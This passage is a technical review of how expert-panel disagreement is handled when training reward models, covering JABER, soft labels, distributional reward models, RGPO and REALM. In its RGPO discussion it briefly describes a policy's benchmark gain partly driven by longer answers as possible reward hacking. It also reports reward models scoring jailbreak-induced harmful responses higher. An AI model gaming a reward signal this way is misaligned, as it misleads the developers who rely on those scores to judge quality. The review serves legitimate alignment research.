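The developer also has to decide how much review each item deserves. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, offer a method that plans the reviews one at a time. It starts with a label that the developer already holds, which could be a panel's verdict. At each step, the developer can

- accept the label,
- ask another reviewer whether the label is right,
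- get a fresh label, which replaces the current one if they differ,
- pay for a final ruling, or
- leave the item without a label.

The method assigns a loss to each review and to a wrong or missing final label. It then chooses the step with the lowest expected total loss, considering what the developer could do after each possible answer.

Two facts are hidden from the developer. One is whether the current label is correct, and the other is whether the reviewers share an active bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *JABER* assigns a probability to every combination of the two and updates these probabilities after each review. The chance that a review supports the current label is

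P(support) = sigmoid(w + b) if the label is correct

P(support) = sigmoid(−w + b) if the label is wrong

Here w measures how informative that type of review is, and b is the effect of the shared bias, which is zero when the bias is inactive. The table uses values from the paper's worked example, in which the bias favours the current label. For another opinion, w is 1 and an active bias adds 2. For a fresh label, w is 1.2 and an active bias adds 0.8.

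| Hidden situation | Another opinion supports the label | A fresh label agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct, no bias | 73% | 77% |
| Label wrong, bias active | 73% | 40% |
| Label wrong, no bias | 27% | 23% |
| Label correct, bias active | 95% | 88% |

In the first two rows, another opinion supports the label equally often whether the label is correct or is a wrong one that the bias supports, so no number of further opinions can separate the two cases. A fresh label can separate them because the bias affects it less.

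Ignoring the bias leads to false confidence. Suppose the label is wrong and the bias is active, but the developer starts out 50% sure that the label is right. After ten further opinions, a developer who treats them as independent will typically be about 99% sure. A developer who allows for a 25% chance of bias will settle at 75%, no matter how many opinions come in.

Yang and colleagues found a real case of this among language-model judges. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, follow-up judgments supported 68.8% of the correct first choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones, so the extra agreement carried almost no information about which first choices were correct.

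#### How costs decide the next step

In the worked example, the loss is 1 for another opinion, 3 for a fresh label, 8 for a final ruling, 20 for a wrong label and 10 for a missing one. The developer is 50% sure of the label and thinks there is a 50% chance of bias.

If the developer believes that the label is almost certainly either correct with the bias inactive or wrong with the bias active, a fresh label is the best first step. Its expected total cost is 9.3, compared with 10.3 for another opinion and 10.0 for accepting the label now. If the developer believes that the bias is almost never active unless the label is correct, another opinion is best, with an expected total cost of 5.9 compared with 6.5 for a fresh label. The second belief is rather artificial, but it shows that the developer can't choose well by tracking the label and the bias separately.

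The formulas also give a simple test for a final ruling. Compared with accepting the label immediately, a ruling pays if it raises the chance of a correct label by more than

cost of the ruling / cost of a wrong label

In the example, the ruling would have to raise the chance that the label is correct by 40 percentage points. If a wrong label cost 80 instead of 20, the ruling would have to raise it by only 10 points. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time would then be worth paying for whenever the developer is less than 75% sure of the current label.

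#### How well it worked

In simulations with known parameters, expensive errors and a single type of bias, *JABER* reduced total cost by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracks the label and the bias separately. In one setting with two types of bias and a 50% chance that the starting label was correct, *JABER* accepted a wrong label in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a version that ignored shared bias.

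When the penalty for a wrong label was low, however, it accepted more wrong labels than the version with separate tracking (26.4% compared with 21.5% in the corresponding setting) because it spent less on reviews. The penalty therefore has to reflect the damage a wrong label can do in training.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label. They gave the reviewers a shared background text that was sometimes misleading. One false claim said that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The background text gave the date as 22 September, and both another opinion and a fresh label accepted the claim as true. The method estimated a 76% chance that they were right, but still referred the claim for a final ruling. The arbiter looked up the evidence without seeing the background text and restored the correct label.

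*JABER* ended with no errors on the 40 claims, while the version that ignored shared bias made one. But several simpler policies also made none. One of them used a fixed order of reviews and took the same steps on every claim, so choosing the order as the answers came in brought no benefit. With only 40 claims, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

The reviewers and the arbiter were all language models, so the test doesn't show how physicians would behave. The method also depends on estimates that a developer may not have. In an experiment on health questions with conflicting sources, the method estimated that fresh labels were 73% accurate, but they were 80% accurate. Because of this error, it left every question unlabelled, although using the fresh labels would have cost less at low review prices.

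For a small expert panel, the hardest requirement is probably that the developer specify in advance which features might bias reviewers and how strongly each type of review responds to them. The simulations also gave the final arbiter little or no exposure to these biases. A senior physician who learned from the same outdated dosing table as the panel would not meet that condition, but a pharmacist checking current prescribing data might.

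The method also assigns the same penalty to every wrong label. A developer training a reward model could set a higher penalty for pairs where they suspect the panel members share a mistake, such as those that compare a confidently stated dose with one adjusted for kidney function. More of these pairs would then go to a final ruling, even when the panel had been unanimous.

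## Soft labels: training on the split itself

A soft label keeps the panel's disagreement in the training data, whereas majority vote and adjudication reduce it to a single answer. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, gives the example of three radiologists who read an ultrasound sign differently. The label could record the distribution of their opinions instead of forcing a consensus.

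### What the loss does with a split vote

The general loss from the first section already accepts a probability as its label:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

This is the cross-entropy between the label y and the reward model's prediction P. In a Bradley–Terry model, P is the sigmoid of A's lead over B, d = r(A) − r(B). The slope of the loss with respect to d is then

slope = P − y

Training widens A's lead while P is below y and narrows it while P is above y. The loss is lowest when P equals y, at

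d = ln[y / (1 − y)]

With a soft label from a two-to-one vote, the lead settles at ln 2, or about 0.69. With a hard label of 1, P never quite reaches y, so training keeps widening the lead.

| A's current lead | P | Push from a hard label | Push from a two-to-one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 wider | 0.17 wider |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.33 wider | none |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 wider | 0.21 narrower |
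| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 wider | 0.32 narrower |

A real reward model uses the same weights for every pair, so it may not reach 0.69 on any particular one.

The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising this loss fits the model's win probabilities to the human win rates. Even with a perfect fit, the loss equals the label's entropy, which is 0.64 for a two-to-one vote. A higher training loss with soft labels therefore doesn't mean a worse reward model.

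Because the loss is linear in y, one label of 0.67 gives the same average loss as three records, two for A and one for B. Training on every individual vote is therefore a form of soft-label training, although pairs with more votes carry more weight. In practice, the two methods can still produce different results. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared soft labels with three ways of training on the annotators' votes as hard labels. When each item had only a few annotations, models trained in any of these three ways predicted the annotators' answers better than models trained on soft labels, at every number of annotators tested. A developer with small panels should at least keep the individual votes and try both methods.

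### How little three votes reveal

With three physicians, the share voting for A can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the soft label can't be 0.80 even if 80% of all qualified physicians would prefer A. In that case, a random panel of three would vote unanimously for A 51% of the time, two to one for A 38% of the time, and by a majority for B 10% of the time. The standard error of the vote share is 0.23 with three physicians and 0.18 with five, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 physicians.

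Add-one smoothing makes the labels less extreme by adding one imaginary vote to each side. If k of n experts prefer A, the label becomes

y = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

A three-of-three vote becomes a label of 0.80, and a two-of-three vote becomes 0.60. The best-fitting leads are then 1.39 and 0.41, so even a unanimous vote no longer widens the lead without limit.

The formula gives the average of the plausible shares if every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the vote. A developer can check this assumption, because it implies that two random experts would agree on two-thirds of pairs. The professionals in GDPval agreed about 71% of the time, so one imaginary vote per side would suit them fairly well. If experts agree on 80% of pairs, a third of a vote per side fits better, and the labels for 3–0 and 2–1 votes become 0.91 and 0.64.

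Smoothing also biases the labels. Raw vote shares are imprecise but unbiased, so in the example above they average 0.80 over many similar pairs, and a reward model that generalises across those pairs can learn that figure. Smoothed labels average 0.68 on the same pairs, however many the developer collects. Smoothing therefore helps most on unusual pairs, where the reward model might otherwise memorise a unanimous vote that occurred by chance.

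Label smoothing differs from training on soft labels because it makes every hard label less certain by the same amount, however the votes were split. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the human disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels, and 0.45 to 0.49 with label smoothing at five different strengths. Accuracy barely differed between the methods.

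Kohli then built soft labels from smaller groups of annotators. About ten per item gave most of the improvement in matching the human distribution, but learning which items were ambiguous took 20 to 50. A panel of three to five is well short of both. These thresholds may be different for expert preferences, because the training set had only 2,179 items and the task required no specialist knowledge. Kohli doesn't expect the exact numbers to carry over.

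### Share, correctness and strength

A label of 0.67 could mean that two-thirds of experts prefer A, that A has a 67% chance of being correct, or that A is moderately better. Often only some of these are true.

In the earlier panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, Expert 1 chose B and the other two chose A. The share of experts who chose B is 1/3, but the probability that B is correct is 0.80. A reward model trained on the share would score A 0.69 higher than B, while one trained on the probability would score B 1.39 higher than A.

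Vote shares can also mislead when all the experts are equally accurate. For the three physicians with a 10% blind spot, the figures are:

| Vote | Share for the majority's answer | Share after add-one smoothing | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two to one | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

On this panel, labels set to the raw vote share put too much confidence in unanimous votes and too little in split ones. Smoothing fixes neither problem, because the smoothed labels still put less confidence in split votes than in unanimous ones.

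The right target depends on the question. For the safe dose, the developer wants the probability that an answer is correct. For how much caution to write out, the share of experts who prefer each answer may be the better target. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this view and trains its reward models to reproduce the observed preference fractions instead of treating minority votes as noise.

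Neither target measures how much better one answer is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs the information. If including it lowers the benefit by one unit for 80% of customers and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%, the average customer gains 3.2 units. The answer with the information still loses 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 points lower than the answer without it.

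Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against all the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a developer who cares how strong preferences are has to ask about that directly.

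In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses, two students per pair, and say whether the preferred response was a little or much better. At another time, the same students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

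Part of that mismatch is probably due to chance, since two students per item are too few to measure disagreement well. But if the format matters as much as Dsouza and Kovatchev believe, a two-to-one vote partly reflects how the developer asked the question.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two answers' scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. A gap of zero could mean that every expert finds the answers equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

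A distributional reward model avoids this by predicting a range of scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread σ represents differences between judges or criteria, so it doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

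Their other version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, so it can have two peaks. If half of the experts give a response 1 and half give it 5, a normal distribution fitted to these scores peaks at 3, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that real annotators often divide into clusters or opposite camps instead of varying slightly around an average. Another follow-up, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), also predicts probabilities for a set of ordered ratings.

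#### Detecting a hidden criterion

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models' input didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For the mean-and-spread model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data shows that the model captured the conflict between the criteria.

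This method compared judgments on similar pairs, so it didn't need several votes on the same pair. A distributional model might therefore learn where experts disagree even if most pairs have only two or three votes.

Predicting disagreement did not by itself make the scores safer. The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 30.5% and 32.1% for the two distributional models. The distributional models did better than the standard one only when the researchers scored each response by the low end of its predicted range.

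#### Fixing the scale of the spread

Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. A two-to-one split fits a mean gap of 0.43 with a combined spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 4.3 with a spread of 10.

They prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per response solve this. Each label records whether the response exceeds a fixed threshold, which could stand for "acceptable" or "good". Let τ_1 and τ_2 be the thresholds, and let z_1 and z_2 be the normal scores for the proportions of judges who place the response above each one. Then

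σ = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

μ = τ_1 + σ × z_1

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of experts call a response acceptable while 50% call it good. Then z_1 is 1 and z_2 is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with diverging preferences, but they took their threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges. A single score per response doesn't measure how much experts disagree about that response, and it can carry over the scoring model's mistakes. Asking the panel these two questions would be closer to what the theory requires.

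### Testing reward models on divided pairs

*Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, gives the most direct evidence on how reward models treat divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, and left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. They listed ten causes of disagreement, and a pair could have several. The first section gave the figures for two of these causes, length and mistakes.

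| Source of disagreement | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
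| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some of these causes have practical remedies. A developer can rewrite an ambiguous prompt, or set a policy on when the model should refuse. A developer who treated every split as a matter of taste would miss these remedies.

#### What standard reward models learned

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict the combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

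They also trained Bradley–Terry models on every vote, which is close to soft-label training. On MultiPref, this reduced the model's average confidence in its choice from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with a clear winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that annotators agreed were tied. The model became less confident overall without learning which pairs people would disagree about.

The researchers measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Bradley–Terry models, they took a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

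#### A model that separates ties from conflict

Their own distributional model also predicts a mean and a spread for each response. It treats the difference between two scores as normally distributed and uses fixed cut-offs to convert it into labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training fits the predicted proportions of these labels to the annotators' actual labels. The model also allows for annotators giving similar scores to similar responses.

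If two responses have the same mean and their difference has a spread of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties. With a spread of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, evenly divided between A and B. A Bradley–Terry model predicts a 0.50 probability that A is preferred in both cases. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the spread, which can't be determined from comparisons that record only the preferred response.

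| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-spread method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

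The earlier method, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignores ties and strengths. The new method matched the accuracy of a standard reward model and was better at detecting divided pairs, but an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 is still modest. A developer could use the new method to choose which pairs should get more votes, but not to decide which pairs are safe to leave alone.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in language models that judge other models' answers. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and on 73.1% of pairs where people agreed. They also used the model that predicts scores from 1 to 5 to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by such a judge. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred those that complied. Replacing a divided panel with a language-model judge may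 therefore hide the disagreement and favour one side of it.

### Skin conditions without a certain diagnosis

A patient's skin condition has a correct diagnosis, even if nobody can make it from a photograph, whereas preferences about style may have no correct answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied a dataset in which several dermatologists each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses from 419 conditions. The usual method adds up the rankings, giving a dermatologist's first choice more weight than the second, and treats the top condition as the truth.

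In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. The two conditions ranked so closely that either could plausibly be the top diagnosis.

Stutz and colleagues separate two kinds of doubt. The photograph may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, or the panel may have too few dermatologists to show what the profession as a whole would say. Their method generates many plausible soft labels for each case instead of one. A reliability setting controls how much these labels vary, and the researchers tried a range of values because they couldn't know the right one.

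If a panel of three votes two to one for A, the assumption behind add-one smoothing implies a 90% chance that between 25% and 90% of the whole profession prefers A, and a 69% chance that most of it does. After a unanimous vote for A, the chance that most of the profession prefers A is 94%. A single label, 0.60 for the split vote or 0.80 for the unanimous one, does not show this uncertainty.

For at least a quarter of the skin cases, the top diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible labels the researchers used. When they also scored classifiers on the second and third most likely conditions, the results fell sharply and a different classifier came out best. A developer who compares reward models by their agreement with majority labels could likewise choose the wrong one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise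 Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random when the true answers are very uncertain.

*Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) tested lists of possible diagnoses designed to include the right one 72% of the time. The lists were calibrated using only the top label for each case, and they fell short of that target by about 10% on average when measured against the dermatologists' full opinions.

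Two dermatologists also reviewed the cases with the least certain labels. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to annotator mistakes. The review was informal and covered only selected cases, but it fits the HealthBench finding that missing context leads physicians to disagree. For such cases, a soft label reflects the uncertainty better than a forced diagnosis, but taking another photograph may be more useful than either.

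### Errors that soft labels keep

As with the blind-spot panel, a mistake that every physician makes gets a raw soft label of 1. Add-one smoothing lowers it to 0.80, but the reward model still learns to score the wrong answer 1.39 points higher on every such pair. A distributional model doesn't help either, because it predicts little disagreement where the panel had none. A rule that penalises disputed responses would therefore not penalise these answers.

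*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both image-recognition models and dermatologists consistently misclassify. The dermatologists' kappa with the correct diagnosis fell from 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these, while their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. Selecting hard images guarantees a low kappa with the correct diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why the dermatologists still agreed with one another more often than chance. Some of them evidently gave the same wrong answers, and a soft label would have recorded that agreement as confidence.

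Averaging can also create a target that no expert supports. For example, half of physicians might prescribe a full course of an antibiotic and the other half none. Both groups rank a half course second, a vague answer third and the other group's choice last. The half course beats the vague answer every time and each of the other two answers half the time, so it wins 67% of its comparisons. The full course and no treatment each win 50%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes therefore scores the half course highest, even though every physician prefers another option.

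A compromise like this may be acceptable when the disagreement is about length, since a medium-length answer could suit both sides well enough, but a compromise between two treatments may be worse than either one. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries carries the same risk, because they wanted different things from a chatbot. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can fail this way if they end by reducing several acceptable answers to one target.

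A distributional model can reveal the two camps if its predicted distribution can have more than one peak, but training the policy still requires a score to maximise. The developer could train a separate reward model for each camp, or decide which guideline the policy should follow and label the pairs accordingly. Both options require knowing which expert cast which vote, so the developer should store the experts' identities with the vote shares.

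## Training experiments: weighting experts in preference data

A developer who records which expert cast each vote can also use that information during training, instead of deciding every label beforehand. Researchers have tried this in several ways, mostly with crowd workers or simulated experts.

Many of these experiments skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) calculates a response's reward from the policy itself:

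score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Here β is a constant. DPO fits these scores to the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a wrong label directly affects the policy.

### Dawid–Skene labels with agreement weights

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents RGPO, a method that uses a Dawid–Skene model to choose the labels and then weights each pair by how well its annotators agreed. Annotators can vote for A, B or a tie, so each confusion matrix is three by three. RGPO gives each pair its most probable label and drops the pairs labelled as ties, because DPO needs a winner.

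An annotator's reliability score is the average of their chances of recognising each of the three true labels. Someone who always identifies the better answer but never reports a tie would score 0.67, so the score partly measures willingness to report ties.

For the weights, RGPO ignores tie votes and adds up the reliability scores on each side. If p is the share for answer A, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

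weight = ½ × [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1]

The entropy H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and Huang and colleagues usually set λ to 1. With equally reliable experts, the formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88, a two-to-one pair 0.54 and an evenly split pair 0.50, so the weighting is fairly mild. Unlike a soft label, it doesn't limit how far the reward model can score the winner above the loser, because it keeps the hard label.

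#### Gains and losses

Huang and colleagues trained on the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref, whose 227 annotators include some domain experts, and in HelpSteer2. They used two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three training losses: DPO; SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token; and IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The baselines gave every vote equal weight and also dropped ties.

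The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks, without and with RGPO. The length-controlled figure estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were as long as the reference answers.

| Data and model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | DPO | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
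| | SimPO | 52.6 → 53.3 | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 |
| | IPO | 43.1 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 |
| MultiPref, Qwen | DPO | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| | SimPO | 69.1 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| | IPO | 57.9 → 59.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | DPO | 29.0 → 29.4 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |
| | SimPO | 12.3 → 25.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |
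| | IPO | 31.3 → 32.6 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | DPO | 40.3 → 39.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| | SimPO | 23.3 → 31.4 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| | IPO | 40.6 → 40.0 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates and lowered four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Some of the largest gains only partly made up for a failed run. For example, Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any preference training, 6.1% after SimPO on HelpSteer2, and 26.1% with RGPO.

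The paper's settings list a single random seed, so the significance tests probably don't cover the variation between training runs. That variation may be large. When Huang and colleagues varied λ between 0.5 and 3, the length-controlled win rate of Llama with DPO on MultiPref moved between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear pattern. This range is about as wide as the gain over plain DPO.

The highest of those figures came at λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66, so all pairs count almost equally. Using 1 − H directly as the weight, which gives two-to-one votes almost no weight, produced 35.5%, no better than plain DPO. These results offer little evidence that training should strongly discount divided pairs.

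In the ablation, Huang and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn, again for Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the labels. The weights helped a little when added to them, but not on their own.

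#### Better labels or fewer divided pairs

The Dawid–Skene step also reduced the number of pairs used to train the policy. The share of ties rose from 12.3% to 29.0% on MultiPref and from 11.7% to 31.9% on HelpSteer2. Since both versions drop ties, RGPO trained on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,200. Training time fell by about 19%, which matches the drop in pairs, though Huang and colleagues present the shorter time as a benefit of cleaner supervision.

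The model can infer a tie because annotators disagree, even if the two answers aren't equally good, and RGPO then discards the comparison. Suppose annotators facing equally good answers choose A 35% of the time, B 35% and a tie 30%. When one answer is better, they choose it 75% of the time, a tie 15% and the worse answer 10%. If all three true labels are equally common, votes of A, A, B and "tie" make a true tie the most probable label, at 57%, although A received twice as many votes as B.

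So the gains may come from leaving out divided pairs rather than from knowing which annotators to trust. The HelpSteer2 results also suggest this. That dataset has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed annotations as coming from one annotator, all the second-listed as coming from another, and so on for six positions. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which they take as evidence of systematic differences. But only pairs with extra votes have the later positions, so the differences may come from the pairs. Even if the differences are real, a position may combine many people, and weighting it can't separate the good annotators from the poor ones.

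Huang and colleagues could have tested this explanation by training with plain DPO after dropping the same number of the most divided pairs. In their closest comparison, they removed votes that annotators had marked as low-confidence. The resulting model scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about halfway between plain DPO and RGPO, but this removed only 4% of the votes, while RGPO dropped a further 17% of all pairs. They ran no baseline with soft labels or adjudicated labels, so their results don't show how reliability weighting compares with either.

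The outcomes were also benchmark win rates, which don't measure resistance to reward hacking. Qwen's largest gain came with SimPO on MultiPref, where RGPO raised the raw win rate by 16 points but the length-controlled rate by only 7. The raw rate started below the length-controlled rate and ended above it. This suggests that longer answers accounted for part of the gain, which is a possible sign of reward hacking.

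### Learning expertise during fine-tuning

The Dawid–Skene model needs several votes on the same item, because it judges experts by their agreement with one another. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by comparing each expert with the model they are training. Their method applies to tasks with K fixed answers. It assumes that

P(expert i reports y) = β_i × P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

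Expert i answers as the model would with probability β_i and otherwise guesses. Training adjusts the model and every β_i together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. One label per item is enough, since each expert's labels can be compared with the model's predictions instead of other experts' labels.

Suppose there are two answers and β_i is 0.8. If the model gives the expert's answer a 90% chance, the label has 88% of the effect on the model that it would have in ordinary training. If the model gives that answer only a 10% chance, the effect falls to 44%, because the expert may have been guessing.

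#### Crowd workers and trained raters

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and the sentiment of film reviews. REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points with one label per item and 1.6 points with all labels kept. With all labels kept, it beat training on Dawid–Skene labels by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

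These tests favoured weighting, because the researchers kept only the workers who agreed most and least with the gold labels. The researchers also tested REALM on online comments that trained raters of similar quality had labelled for emotion, and it scored between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best alternative. A panel of qualified physicians is probably more like those trained raters than like a crowd of only the most and least accurate workers.

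#### Simulated experts

The simulations mostly used three experts, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in the hardest mix. Wrong answers were random, concentrated on a neighbouring option, or fixed for each expert. REALM beat training on the raw labels in 152 of 162 settings, by five points on average. In a separate test where all three experts labelled every item, a model trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 19% on a set of four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one trained with REALM scored 57%.

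The fixed-error condition was easier than intended on two of the five datasets. With experts numbered from zero, an error by expert i selects the option i + 1 places after the true one, wrapping round at the end of the list. The second expert's "errors" on two-option questions therefore land on the true answer, as do the third expert's on three-option questions. This explains why the two larger models' results on two-option questions are identical for all three mixes of expertise. Seven of REALM's ten defeats came from the three-option dataset under this kind of noise. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute them to that dataset's small size, but a better explanation may be that a supposedly unreliable expert was always right.

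No one has yet tested REALM on preference labels. These labels have only two options, and Ghiasvand and colleagues found expertise hardest to estimate in that case. On two-option questions, REALM estimated β at just 0.28 for an expert with 90% accuracy. Its good results on personal attacks and film reviews, which also have two labels, show that a poor estimate of expertise doesn't always ruin the trained model.

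### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

REALM can ignore a bad expert but can't learn from one who is reliably wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α_k for each expert to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(expert k prefers A) = sigmoid(α_k × [r(A) − r(B)])

Suppose A scores one point higher than B. An expert with a trust of 1 prefers A 73% of the time, one with a trust of 0 picks at random, and one with a trust of −1 prefers A only 27% of the time. A vote for B from the last expert therefore counts as evidence for A. The experts can each judge different pairs, because one reward model is fit to all their votes.

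Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The same ambiguity lets the labels swap in the Dawid–Skene model, and here the reversed solution would produce a policy that pursues the opposite of the goal. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all rewards at zero and trusting all experts equally. The first training step then follows the majority of experts, and later steps reinforce that choice.

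They tested the starting point in 200 simulated runs for each panel of four.

| Panel | Reward points the right way, zero start | Reward points the right way, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs if reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. If they didn't, it generally failed.

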